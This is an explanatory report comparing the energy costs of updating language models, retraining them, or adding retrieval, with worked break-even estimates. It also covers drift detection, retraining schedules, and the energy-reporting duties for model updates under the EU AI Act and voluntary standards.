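Suppose a developer can either update BLOOMz-1B eleven times or use BLOOMz-7B without updating it. If each update uses a quarter as much energy as BLOOMz-1B's original training and fine-tuning, BLOOMz-7B would use less energy in total for up to about 210 million requests, or 190,000 a day for three years. If each update uses only a tenth as much energy as the original training and fine-tuning, BLOOMz-7B would never use less in total.

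BLOOMz-7B has over 12 times as many parameters as the smallest version but used less than twice as much energy per request. The likely reason is that single requests with very short answers leave an A100 mostly idle whichever model it runs. On a busy server the gap should be wider and the break-even lower. (The energy figures are safer to reuse than the emissions. For these models, the emissions work out to about 139 grams per kilowatt-hour, although Luccioni and colleagues give 298 for the data centre's region.)

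Garg, Gaba and colleagues (2026) report a much larger difference in emissions in *Emissions and Performance Trade-off Between Small and Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned models with at most 250 million parameters for six tasks and compared them with three general models of 7 to 671 billion parameters. The small models emitted up to 13,000 times less carbon per request and did about as well on four of the tasks, including judging the tone of reviews and summarising code. They were worse at step-by-step reasoning and much worse at writing code, where the best of them solved 12.8% of problems and the largest general model solved 65.9%.

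That ratio is unreliable. Garg and colleagues measured the small models' emissions but calculated the large models' from an older estimate of 4.32 grams for a 100-token GPT-3 request, scaled by the number of active parameters. For an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model running on electricity of world-average carbon intensity, their rate implies about 60 joules per token. The Qwen 3 measurements range from 0.3 to 0.7 joules per token, including the rest of the data centre's energy use. If the estimate is about 100 times too high, the largest saving falls from 13,000-fold to nearer 100-fold. The small models' figures also look uneven, since two models of similar size differed by a factor of 87 on the same task.

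A hundredfold saving would still be worthwhile for a newspaper that sorts readers' comments. But none of the six tasks tests knowledge of recent events, so the study can't show whether a small model could answer readers' questions about the news.

### CLEER and the closed models

Many developers use closed models, whose energy use they can't measure because they can reach the models only through the provider's service. No company has published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another, according to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026). The Sustainable AI Group, which Sasha Luccioni co-founded, released a method called CLEER in September 2026 to fill the gap.

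The Sustainable AI Group first measured the power used by more than 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on different hardware and with different batch sizes. It estimates a closed model's energy per token from the measurements of the open models that perform most like it, mainly in how fast they produce text. It then multiplies that figure by the number of tokens in a typical chat or coding session. To estimate emissions, it also counts the server, idle machines, cooling and manufacturing, and assumes by default that the electricity comes from on-site gas turbines.

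The estimated energy for the same task varied more than 30-fold between models. Providers' most capable models, such as Claude Opus, used nearly four times as much energy on average as their lightweight ones, such as Claude Haiku. A typical session with an agent, which works through a job in many steps, used 27 times as much as a typical chat with the same model. Newer models were no more efficient than older ones.

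The fourfold gap is close to the 4.6-fold gap assumed for Olmo 3. If the larger model uses 0.3 watt-hours per chat and the small one uses a quarter of that, the larger model's extra energy use reaches 240 megawatt-hours after about 1.1 billion chats, or nearly a million a day for three years. If people used the models as agents instead, and each session took 27 times as much energy as a chat, the break-even would fall to about 40 million sessions, or 36,000 a day over the same period.

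Saporiti (2026) stresses in *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale* that CLEER's figures are estimates. Speed is an ambiguous clue to energy use, because a model may be fast because it is small or because the provider runs it in small batches, which shortens the wait but uses more energy per token. CLEER also assumes the same number of tokens for every model, so a model that tends to write long answers will use more energy than its estimate. Google's Gemini models need a separate method, because outsiders can't measure the energy use of Google's own chips. In early October, the estimates didn't yet cover GPT-6 or Gemini 4. The group's chief executive, Boris Gamazaychikov, told Heatmap News that providers who dispute the figures are welcome to prove them wrong with data.

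### Looking facts up instead of updating

The newspaper could also keep its small model unchanged and give it recent articles with each question. In this method, called retrieval, a small program turns the question into a list of numbers, searches an index for stored passages with similar lists, and adds the best matches to the prompt. The newspaper can add today's articles to the index without changing the model. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) reports only 0.10 kilograms of CO2e for indexing a collection of company reports, compared with about 5 kilograms for sending 330 questions to two commercial models.

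The extra emissions come mainly from the additional text the model has to read each time it is used. *The Cost of Context* (2026) points out that common estimates count only the tokens a model writes, so they would miss most of these emissions. Reading usually takes much less energy than writing. In *Towards Green AI* (2026), reading took the larger share of the energy only when the prompt was far longer than the answer, for instance 4,000 to 8,000 tokens against at most 10. But a long prompt also increases the energy needed to write each token. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) cites measurements in which lengthening the text from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens roughly tripled the energy per token for a 70-billion-parameter model.

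If retrieval adds r to each request, it uses less electricity than updating as long as the number of requests is below Ku ÷ r. The arithmetic gives a first estimate. Training a model with P parameters on T tokens takes about 6PT operations, and reading t extra tokens takes about 2Pt. Dividing one by the other, the size of the model cancels out:

requests per update = 3T ÷ t

The newspaper's quarterly update covers 2 billion tokens. If retrieval adds 2,000 tokens of articles to each question, it uses as much electricity over 3 million questions as one update does. That is 33,000 questions a day for a quarter. At 10,000 a day, retrieval would use about a third as much electricity as updating. At a million a day, it would use 30 times as much, unless the system searched only when a question needed it. These estimates leave out the electricity for searching and the extra electricity for writing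 answers with retrieval, as well as the fine-tuning and testing that each update needs.

*ORANSight-2.0* (2025) allows a check against measurements. Its researchers fine-tuned models on technical documents and computer code for mobile networks, then tested them with and without retrieval on one desktop GPU:

| Model | Energy for 100 answers | With retrieval | Score | Score with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
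| Gemma 2 9B | 2.10 Wh | 2.27 Wh | 0.787 | 0.834 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 2.22 Wh | 2.51 Wh | 0.772 | 0.821 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.96 Wh | 5.41 Wh | 0.829 | 0.820 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 5.20 Wh | 5.89 Wh | 0.795 | 0.854 |

Retrieval raised energy use by 8 to 13%. Fine-tuning took 1.6 to 4.4 watt-hours per 100 examples, which scales to between 2.4 and 6.7 kilowatt-hours for the full set of 151,500. Retrieval would therefore use as much energy as one round of fine-tuning after 1 to 1.4 million requests. At 10,000 questions a day, that would take three to five months, so the newspaper would use slightly less electricity with retrieval than by fine-tuning every quarter.

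The stored passages averaged about 80 words, and full news articles would take more computation to process. The researchers also added retrieval to models that had already learned from the same documents, so the test can't show that retrieval alone would have been enough. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) directly compared retrieval with a light form of fine-tuning on a long series of factual updates. Retrieval gave more accurate answers but nearly doubled the time per answer.

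Gemma 2 9B, the smallest model in the table, scored slightly higher with retrieval than either of the two largest models did without it, and used less than half as much energy. If a small model with retrieval takes less energy both to train and to answer a request, it uses less at any level of demand, so there is no break-even point to calculate. The test questions came from the indexed material, which helps retrieval, but a newspaper's readers also ask about things in its own articles. A larger model that isn't updated would also have to look up recent news, and would use more energy to process the same passages.

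How the developer sets up the search can change energy use by about half. Guo, Gao and Bogner (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Proposed Techniques to Reduce Energy Consumption*, tested a company's question-answering system with an 8-billion Llama model. Dropping weakly related passages and representing text with shorter lists of numbers cut the system's energy use by 47%, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Filtering passages more strictly cut energy use by 51%, but the number of correct answers fell by 71%.

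Retrieval doesn't always keep a model current. In the tests on daily news described earlier, models given relevant articles still did worse on later events than on earlier ones. A newspaper that uses retrieval may therefore still have to update its model, though probably less often than every quarter.

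## How often does a model need retraining?

So far, we have assumed that the newspaper retrains its model every quarter. A developer can retrain on a fixed schedule like this, or wait until a test detects drift, which is a change in the data or in the model's errors. Waiting can save energy, but only if the test is reliable.

### How a drift detector works

Some detectors look only at the incoming data. A common one uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For a model that predicts disk failures, it works like this:

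1. Take one measurement, such as a reading from a disk's sensors, from both the training data and recent data.
2. For every possible value, work out what share of each set lies below it.
3. Find the value at which the two shares differ most.
4. Signal drift if that difference is larger than chance would normally produce in samples of this size.
5. Do the same for the other measurements, and retrain the model if the test signals drift.

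This method works without correct answers to compare against, which helps when engineers would have to investigate each failure to label it. But it can miss changes that matter. For example, people ask who the prime minister is in the same words before and after an election, even though the right answer is different.

Other detectors track the model's errors. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) describes two well-known ones, DDM and ADWIN. DDM signals drift when the error rate rises past a threshold, and ADWIN signals it when a recent window of data differs too much from an older one.

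The threshold is a compromise. Suppose the newspaper tests its model every month on 400 questions from its latest articles, and the model normally gets 90% right. Chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.5 points:

| Alarm if the score falls below | False alarms when nothing has changed | Chance of catching a real fall to 87% |
|---|---|---|
| 88.5% | One month in six | About 80% each month |
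| 85.5% | One month in 700 | About 20% each month |

A false alarm triggers an unnecessary update, which uses 23.5 kilowatt-hours for the newspaper's 1-billion-parameter model, plus the energy for fine-tuning and testing. If the test misses a change, readers get worse answers until a later test catches it. Adding more test questions reduces both risks but takes more work to write them.

### Testing the two policies on failure prediction

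Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, measured the energy and accuracy of both policies. They used three public datasets from large computer systems:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Records | Calendar schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backblaze | Disk failures | About 7 million, from 12 months of 2015 | Monthly |
| Alibaba | Failed computing jobs | 701,000, from two months of 2020 | Weekly |
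| Google | Failed computing jobs | 625,000, from 29 days of 2011 | Daily |

They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on the first half of each dataset. They then fed it the second half one period at a time, as if the data were just arriving.

Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues compared eight retraining strategies with a model they never retrained. Each strategy used either all the data so far or a sliding window, which drops the oldest period whenever a new one arrives. Retraining happened either on a fixed schedule or when one of three versions of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector found a change in the data. KS-ALL compared every measurement, KS-PCA first compressed the measurements into fewer numbers, and KS-FI compared only the measurements that mattered most to the model's predictions. The researchers recorded energy with CodeCarbon on a desktop machine and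 scored accuracy by how reliably the model ranked real failures above non-failures.

With calendar retraining, training on the sliding window took up to about 25% less energy than training on the full history. Accuracy was unchanged on the Backblaze data, rose by 1% on Alibaba's and fell by at most 1.5% on Google's. None of the strategies had much effect on the energy used for predictions.

The detectors themselves used less than 4% of the energy, but some worked badly. On the Alibaba data, KS-ALL never signalled drift, and accuracy was at least 4% lower than with the other retraining strategies. On the Google data, KS-PCA and KS-FI signalled drift so often that they used more energy than retraining every day.

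With the best detector for each dataset, the sliding-window results were:

| Dataset and detector | Energy in the test, calendar | Energy in the test, detector | One-year estimate, calendar | One-year estimate, detector | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backblaze, KS-FI | 6.3 kJ | 5.9 kJ | 12.6 kJ | 11.8 kJ | 6% |
| Alibaba, KS-FI | 191.3 kJ | 106.9 kJ | 2,300 kJ | 1,300 kJ | 44% |
| Google, KS-ALL | 427.0 kJ | 393.7 kJ | 11,100 kJ | 10,200 kJ | 8% |

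(Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues round the savings to 7%, 40% and 10%.)

The yearly estimates are the test results multiplied by 2, 12 and 26, which assumes that the rest of the year would look the same. If those results include the initial training, as the paper's definition of training energy suggests, the Google estimate counts it 26 times. That would make the yearly totals too high and the percentage savings too low.

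A bigger problem is that Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues picked the best detector after seeing the results. KS-ALL was best for Google but useless for Alibaba, while KS-FI was best for Alibaba but wasteful for Google. A developer choosing in advance could easily have lost accuracy or used more energy than by retraining on a fixed schedule.

They also conclude that retraining frequency has a large effect on energy use, partly because the model they retrained daily used the most energy and the one they retrained monthly used the least. But each Alibaba retraining used roughly 40 times as much energy as each Backblaze retraining, so frequency explains only part of the difference.

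### What may not carry over to language models

These models are tiny. The yearly estimate for Google is about 3 kilowatt-hours, less than a tenth of the estimate for one quarterly update of the Twitter model. The percentages might still be useful, but language models differ from these models in ways that affect the percentages too.

A random forest is retrained from scratch each time, so skipping a retraining saves all the energy it would have used. When a language model is updated from its previous version, skipping an update may only postpone the work, because the next update has twice as much new text to cover. Each quarterly update of Olmo 3's small reasoning model took an estimated 27 megawatt-hours, including 12 for fine-tuning and later stages. Merging two updates into one with twice as much text would take 42 megawatt-hours instead of 54, because those later stages would run once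 instead of twice. That saves 22% of the energy rather than 50%.

Dropping old data is also riskier, because a language model updated without replay may forget things its users still need.

Detecting drift is also harder, because a language model's uncertainty is barely any guide to which facts are outdated. Elbadry and colleagues trained a detector that uses the model's internal activity instead. To train and test it, they needed 3,511 questions about facts with known dates of change. The questions were all about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations or owners, so it is unclear whether the detector would work for other kinds of fact.

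For a newspaper, dated test questions seem more practical. *LLMLagBench* (2025) uses 1,713 questions about news events from the previous five years to find the points at which a model's accuracy changes sharply. The researchers selected the questions by checking all 8,400 candidates drafted by a language model by hand. A newspaper could write such questions from its own articles, but keeping the test up to date would take regular work.

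### Weighing stale answers against updates

A drift detector can show that data has changed, but not whether retraining is worthwhile. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis give the example of an estate agency whose customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio flats change, a detector may trigger retraining that hardly improves the answers those customers get.

The retraining method CARA estimates how much accuracy an old model is losing on the questions people ask. One version retrains when that loss passes a threshold, tuned on past data to balance the loss against the cost of retraining. In a test on Australian electricity prices, it retrained 2.4 times on average, compared with 20 for the drift detector ADWIN. The CARA paper's abstract reports better accuracy than drift detectors, but in this test CARA averaged 68% and ADWIN 72%. On a forest-mapping dataset, CARA averaged 66% and ADWIN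 80%. These averages include cases where retraining is very expensive, in which CARA is designed to accept lower accuracy.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, write the trade-off as a cost to minimise. Leaving out a constant multiplier, it is:

total cost = α × r + sum of the error rates in each period

α = c ÷ (e × N)

Here r is the number of updates, c is the cost of one update, e is the cost of one wrong answer and N is the number of answers in each period.

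Suppose the newspaper answers 10,000 questions a day, and its model loses half a percentage point of accuracy for every month since its last update. If each update is the same size, halving the frequency halves the electricity:

| Over one year | Quarterly updates | Half-yearly updates |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 4 | 2 |
| Electricity for updates | 94 kWh | 47 kWh |
| Average accuracy lost to age | 0.75 points | 1.5 points |
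| Wrong answers due to age | About 27,000 | About 55,000 |

In Regol and colleagues' formula, with quarters as the periods, the yearly cost is 4α + 0.03 for quarterly updates and 2α + 0.06 for half-yearly ones, so quarterly updates are better if α is below 0.015. If each update uses 23.5 kilowatt-hours, the newspaper would have to be willing to use at least 1.7 watt-hours to avoid one wrong answer. The largest Llama 3.1 model used about that much for a single response, so the quarterly schedule looks easy to justify.

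If accuracy falls steadily and every update costs the same, the best interval follows from the same trade-off:

months between updates = √(2c ÷ (e × questions per month × accuracy lost per month))

At exactly 1.7 watt-hours per wrong answer, the retraining interval is 4.2 months. Because the formula takes a square root, an update that uses four times as much energy should only double the interval, and four times as many questions should halve it.

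Regol and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of updates worth making over T periods:

r ≤ T − √(α ÷ L)

L is the most that one period's newer data can change a model's error rate. For the newspaper, L is 0.015 and T is 12 quarters, so the limit rules out every update only if α is above about 1.8. In this example, even one well-timed update would stop being worthwhile once α reaches 0.54, so the limit is safe but higher than it needs to be.

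In their tests, ADWIN at its stricter setting retrained the electricity-price model once on average, regardless of the retraining cost. With perfect hindsight, the best number of retrainings was zero when that cost was high and 5.6 when it was low. Their own method forecasts future accuracy from the record of earlier models, and it had the lowest overall cost on six of seven datasets. They class large language models as expensive to retrain but didn't test any. A large N can offset a large c, so frequent updates may still be worthwhile for a popular language model.

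Retraining can matter little when a model's subject is stable, as in retail forecasting. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten kinds of model on sales data from Walmart and online sellers. Retraining half as often nearly halved computing time. For most of the models, the error in predicted sales rose by less than 5% even after a year without retraining. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) adds that less frequent retraining also keeps the forecasts stable. Zanotti attributes the small rise in error to steady demand, but news is a much less stable subject than grocery sales.

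### How fast different knowledge ages

*Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) measured the decline on eight tasks by fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, on examples from one period and testing it on examples from others. For each year of mismatch, the model's score fell by 7.72 F1 points when identifying a politician's party from a tweet and by 0.26 when predicting the star rating of a restaurant review. The balance of Republican and Democratic tweets also reversed during the period, which probably made the political task harder. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) repeated the experiment with other models and got similar results.

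By the square-root formula, a task that ages 30 times as fast needs updates only about five times as often, all else being equal.

How quickly a model becomes outdated depends on the subject within general text too. *TimeLMs* puts the yearly loss on tweets at almost 10%, averaged over all topics. A newspaper's readers ask about politics and sport, where *Mind the Gap* (2021) found that models become outdated faster than on lifestyle topics, and about names and numbers, where they become outdated fastest.

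*Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) trains a model to predict how long a fact will stay true, such as two years for who is a judge on a talent show. The newspaper could use such predictions to look up short-lived facts and rely on the model for the rest. In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) found that language models' confidence and response to updates already differ between changeable and fixed facts.

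The newspaper example assumes a steady decline, which holds on some timescales but not others. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) reports a straight-line decline from year to year, but also a seasonal pattern, with models doing relatively well on text from the same month in other years. Dai and colleagues found that the accuracy of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B on news questions began to fall faster after the training cutoff. If models lose more accuracy in the early months than a straight line suggests, the best retraining interval is shorter.

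### Few large updates or many small ones?

Öncel and colleagues recommend short runs repeated periodically, because the gains levelled off early. They tested only single updates, however, and another of their results favours fewer of them. The loss of about 0.6 old answers for each new one is only part of the line they fitted to their measurements, which also includes a fixed loss:

answers lost = 0.6 × answers gained + 2.5

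Both are percentages of the questions asked. By this formula, an update does more good than harm only if it corrects more than about 6% of the answers. Four small updates would also incur the fixed 2.5-point loss four times. Some of that loss probably comes from guesses that changed by chance, so it may not add up this way over successive updates.

Small updates cause more forgetting if developers repeat the same text to make up for having little of it. In *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (2021), eight passes over a small collection caused more forgetting than four passes over a larger one, even though they took a fifth as many training steps. Repetition may not help the model learn, either. Öncel and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B on their 6 billion tokens about seven times, and it scored the same as after one pass.

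Long chains of updates also need carefully chosen learning rates, as *TiC-LM* found when updating monthly. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) reports that adjusting the rate according to how far the weights had moved from their original values greatly reduced forgetting, with almost no loss of new learning. Those models matched images with text, so the same method may not suit a language model.

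A direct test would be to train copies of one language model on the same year of text, split into one, four or twelve updates, with equal computation for each schedule. Without such a test, the newspaper has little reason to update more often than its readers' questions require.

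## What must developers report, and what rules have been proposed for model maintenance?

Developers decide for themselves how often to update a model. In the European Union, developers of larger models must record how much energy training used, but they don't have to publish the figure.

### The EU AI Act

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. A provider is usually the organisation that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. The documentation must include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model", but it doesn't have to include carbon emissions. A provider that doesn't know the energy consumption can estimate it from the computing resources it used.

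According to AlgorithmWatch (2023), a campaign group, the European Parliament had wanted to go further and proposed that companies should measure both the energy and the resources their models consume. Critics objected that this would be complicated and burden small firms. Euronews (2024) reported that a Commission official later said AI's energy use had come up in the negotiations but "it was hardly possible to measure it".

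The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its documentation form has these fields for energy and computation:

| Field | What the provider enters |
|---|---|
| Training energy | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures, and the method used |
| Training computation | Number of operations, and the method used |
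| Training time | Days, and number of chip-days by type of chip |
| Inference | Operations needed for a test task chosen by the provider, such as writing 100,000 tokens |

The inference field covers only computation, because energy use also depends on the hardware and on how the provider runs the model. None of these fields records the carbon intensity or PUE, so the form alone isn't enough to calculate emissions.

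The energy figure for training can vary widely with the method used to estimate it. The form's own example of 200,000 H100-days, or 4.8 million chip-hours, comes to 3.4 gigawatt-hours at the chip's power rating, but 6.0 gigawatt-hours with the measured power and overheads from Olmo 3. The provider could enter either figure, as long as it described the method. If a cloud company withholds the information needed for an estimate, the provider can enter "N/A" and explain what is missing.

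Only the authorities can see the energy figures. They must request the figures through the Commission's AI Office, give a legal basis and keep what they receive confidential. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing the information but doesn't require it.

The documentation duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

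Some open models are exempt. To qualify, the developer must let anyone use, change and share the model free of charge, and must publish its weights and information about its design and use. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the usual formula, the original 70-billion-parameter Apertus took about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, and Olmo 3 is below it too. If their licences meet the conditions, the developers of these models had no duty under the Act to document training energy, though they published two of the most detailed public accounts of it.

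A later package of changes is meant to simplify the Act. The European Commission says it includes simpler technical documentation for mid-sized companies and fewer registration requirements, but neither change removes the energy entry for general-purpose models.

The Commission can also set a standard way to measure energy through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It was still gathering evidence this spring through a consultation that ran until 15 May and could also lead to an energy label for AI, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). The consultation covered training, inference and hardware, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. The French telecoms regulator, Arcep (2025), supports a common method so that people can compare the largest providers' models. A separate draft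 regulation, the European Commission's *Rating scheme for data centres in the EU* (2026), would rate data centres rather than AI models.

### Does an update trigger new reporting?

What developers must report depends on who does the training and how much computation it takes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the EU's AI Act. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle a dispute over the Act's meaning, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

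A model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and its training took more than 10²³ operations. The newspaper's 1-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens, took 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundredth of that threshold, so the newspaper would almost certainly have nothing to report, however often it updated the model. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model took roughly 2.5 × 10²³ operations, which is above the threshold.

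For models above it, the Commission treats the start of the main pretraining run as the beginning of a model's life. Whatever the same provider does to the model afterwards is part of that life:

| Who trains | What they do | What they must document |
|---|---|---|
| The original provider | Continued training | A revision of the existing documentation |
| The original provider | Retraining from scratch | Probably a new model, with its own documentation |
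| Another company | Continued training with up to a third of the original computation | Normally nothing |
| Another company | Continued training with more than a third | Its own changes only |

The second row is an inference from the Commission's definition, since retraining from scratch involves a new main pretraining run.

Companies that follow the Code must revise their documentation for updated versions and keep the old documents for ten years after the model's release. The AI Office could therefore work out an update's energy use by comparing two versions of the form, if the company adds each update to a running total. The form doesn't specify whether the training figure should cover only the latest update or all training so far.

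The one-third test excludes most updates by other companies. Further training of Olmo 3's small model on 300 billion tokens would take about 5% of the original computation. Even Apertus 1.5, a large update, used about 13% as many tokens as the original for the 70B model and 27% for the 8B. The Commission doesn't explain whether a company should add successive updates together. If each one counts separately, eleven updates of 5% each would be exempt, even though they add up to 55% of the original computation.

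The Commission expects few companies to pass the test now and describes it as mainly forward-looking. A company that passes documents only its own training, so anyone who wants to know the model's total energy use has to combine two companies' records.

Updates count towards a model's total training compute, so they can take it past the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Suppose a provider trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and each update adds 5%. The third update takes the total past the threshold, and the provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that this will happen. Crossing the threshold also brings safety and security duties, and removes any open-source exemption from documenting energy use.

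The Commission leaves most development compute out of this total. Providers don't have to count exploratory research or failed experiments in generating data, although they do count the compute used to generate private training data with another model. The form has no equivalent rules for energy. A provider that applied the compute rules to energy could leave out most of its electricity use, since development took about 81% of the GPU energy for Olmo 3.

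### The United States and voluntary standards

US policy has lagged behind the growth of data centres, although state and federal regulators are paying them more attention, according to *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). A 2024 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, would have created a voluntary system for reporting AI's environmental effects, but it didn't pass in that Congress. California's 2023 climate disclosure law, SB 253, covers the total emissions of companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue, so readers couldn't identify the emissions from a single model or update.

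Technical standards go further, but companies can choose whether to use them. The G7's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026) lists several:

| Standard | Published or led by | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|
| L.1801 / ES 204 135 | ITU and ETSI, two telecoms standards bodies | Training and inference, full life cycle |
| P7100 | IEEE, an engineering association | Training and inference |
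| Spec 2314 | AFNOR, the French standards body | Training and inference, full life cycle |
| TR 20226 | ISO and IEC | Inference |
| SCI for AI | Green Software Foundation | Training and inference |

P7100 would cover energy, water, carbon, materials and computing efficiency, and would separate AI work from other jobs on shared machines. TR 20226 is a technical report that describes possible measures for later standards to use. The G7 doesn't mention model updates in any of its descriptions. A full life-cycle assessment should include updates, but two developers following the same standard could still divide the emissions between versions differently.

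Voluntary reporting is still patchy, at least in research. Eimler and colleagues checked all 396 papers from a 2025 conference on AI in education. Of these, 257 used a language model, but only 85 gave any information about computing costs and 57 mentioned sustainability. Many of the researchers used commercial models whose energy use they couldn't measure, but they could at least have reported the model and the number of tokens.

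### The Olmo team's four recommendations

Morrison and colleagues end their study of Olmo 3 with four proposals for better reporting.

They first want developers to report every stage, including data generation and everything after pretraining. This would show how much electricity an update uses to repeat the later stages. In the earlier example of Olmo 3's larger reasoning model, those stages tripled the electricity for an update. However, a breakdown by stage could reveal a company's methods to its competitors.

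They also propose that developers report development compute, even if only as a multiple of the compute used in the final training run. For Olmo 3, the multiple would be about five. Morrison and colleagues argue that their own study shows such accounting is practical. A single number also reveals less about a company's methods than a list of experiments would.

However, a multiple can be misleading for an update, because it depends on how the developer divides the experiments among versions. One example is Olmo 3's small reasoning model, with 324 megawatt-hours for the first training and 27 for each of eleven updates. At Olmo 3's ratio, the first training involves about 1,360 megawatt-hours of experiments. If the developer assigns them all to the first version, each update has a multiple of 1. If it divides them equally among the twelve versions, each update has a multiple of about 5, and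 the first version's falls from 5.2 to 1.4. The total is the same either way, so a developer should also publish the electricity used for experiments in megawatt-hours.

The third proposal is for developers to disclose the data centre's PUE, water use, type of cooling and sources of power. This would let outsiders turn energy into emissions, which they can't do from the EU form. It costs little for a developer that runs its own data centre, but one that rents chips depends on the operator. (Olmo 3's data centre used no water for cooling, so all the water in its footprint came from generating the electricity.)

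The last proposal is that chip makers publish their manufacturing emissions. NVIDIA has begun to do this, but its figures leave out the rest of the server. Better figures would matter most on clean grids. Manufacturing adds 58% to the emissions from electricity on a very clean grid, but only about 5% on a dirty one, by Richart and colleagues' figures.

### Reporting energy across versions

A rule could also require developers to report the energy used for all versions of a model together. The earlier example of a model trained on 15 trillion tokens and brought up to date four times shows why:

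| Plan | Latest training run | All training behind the latest version | Training for every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update chain | 1.3 trillion tokens | 20.2 trillion | 20.2 trillion |
| Retraining from scratch | 19 trillion tokens | 19 trillion | 85 trillion |

The middle column is close to how the Commission counts computation for the systemic-risk threshold. By that measure, the update chain looks slightly worse than retraining, although retraining used more than four times as much computation overall. The first column understates the chain's computation because it leaves out the original training on which the chain depends. Only the last column includes all the computation the developer used.

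Reporting a total across related models would take little extra work for a developer that already keeps records of each run. Deciding which models belong together is harder, because a company could give each retrained model a new name and restart the count. A single total for all of a company's training would avoid this problem but hide the differences between models.

Totals can also count the same training more than once. If a thousand companies build on one open model and each includes the original training in its figures, the total counts that training a thousand times. Companies could avoid this by reporting the energy used to train the original model separately from the energy they added. The EU form already has a field for the original model, so linking the two records would take little extra work.

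### Requiring evidence that an update helps

A stricter rule would require developers to show that an update improves a model before they release it or train the next one. The quarterly Twitter updates would have failed on the old tweets in Attanasio and colleagues' main test, while the updates that Öncel and colleagues tested on recent news would mostly have passed. A regulator would therefore have to specify what the model is for and test it on questions from the right period. Otherwise, developers could choose a test that gave the result they wanted.

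Eimler and colleagues propose a related measure for research papers, "carbon per accuracy", which divides a model's training emissions by its accuracy. They acknowledge that it can favor undertrained models. Suppose training one model emits 1 kilogram and the model gets half its answers right, while training another emits 10 kilograms and that model gets 90% right. The measure is 2 kilograms for the first and about 11 for the second, so the less accurate model looks more than five times as efficient.

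They suggest another formula, which gives more credit for improvements near the top of the scale:

efficiency = −ln(1 − accuracy) ÷ emissions

The published version of the formula omits the minus sign, which would make every result negative. In the same example, the formula gives 0.69 for the first model and 0.23 for the second. The gap narrows to a factor of three, but the first model still scores higher despite being wrong half the time.

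For updates, it makes more sense to divide the extra emissions by the extra accuracy. OLMo 2 7B gained 5.8 points on multiple-choice questions about later events, for an estimated 25 to 75 kilograms of emissions, or about 4 to 13 kilograms per point. The Twitter updates would fail any threshold for emissions per point on their main test.

The main difficulty is that a developer can test a finished update only after using the electricity to train it. A short pilot run would help if most of the gains come early, as they did in Öncel and colleagues' tests. Testing for drift before starting could also avoid some updates. But a rule like this would need an exception for urgent repairs to safety or security, and small developers would have to write and maintain the tests. The rule seems better suited to large, routine updates than to every change.

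### Sharing checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. If developers shared checkpoints, others could continue training from them instead of starting with random weights. The best checkpoint for this may be one saved before the learning rate falls, but developers don't always release those.

The saving could be large. Suppose ten organisations each want an up-to-date model like the 70-billion-parameter Apertus. They would use about 50 gigawatt-hours if each trained its own from scratch, but about 13 gigawatt-hours if one trained the original and all ten then updated it, assuming each update took 0.84 gigawatt-hours, as the Apertus update did.

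The main drawback for the first developer is commercial, because competitors would benefit from its most expensive work. There is also a safety risk, since a developer can't recall weights once others have copied them. Easier updates could also lead to more of them. In the example, if only ten organisations would otherwise have trained a model, the saving would disappear once about 54 had made an update.

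EU law encourages sharing to some extent, because the open-source exemption reduces paperwork for developers who publish their weights. But the exemption also removes the duty to document energy use for the models that others are most likely to build on. A simple change would be to keep the exemption but still require developers to document training energy. Developers such as the Olmo and Apertus teams already publish this.

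### Do training emissions deserve this attention?

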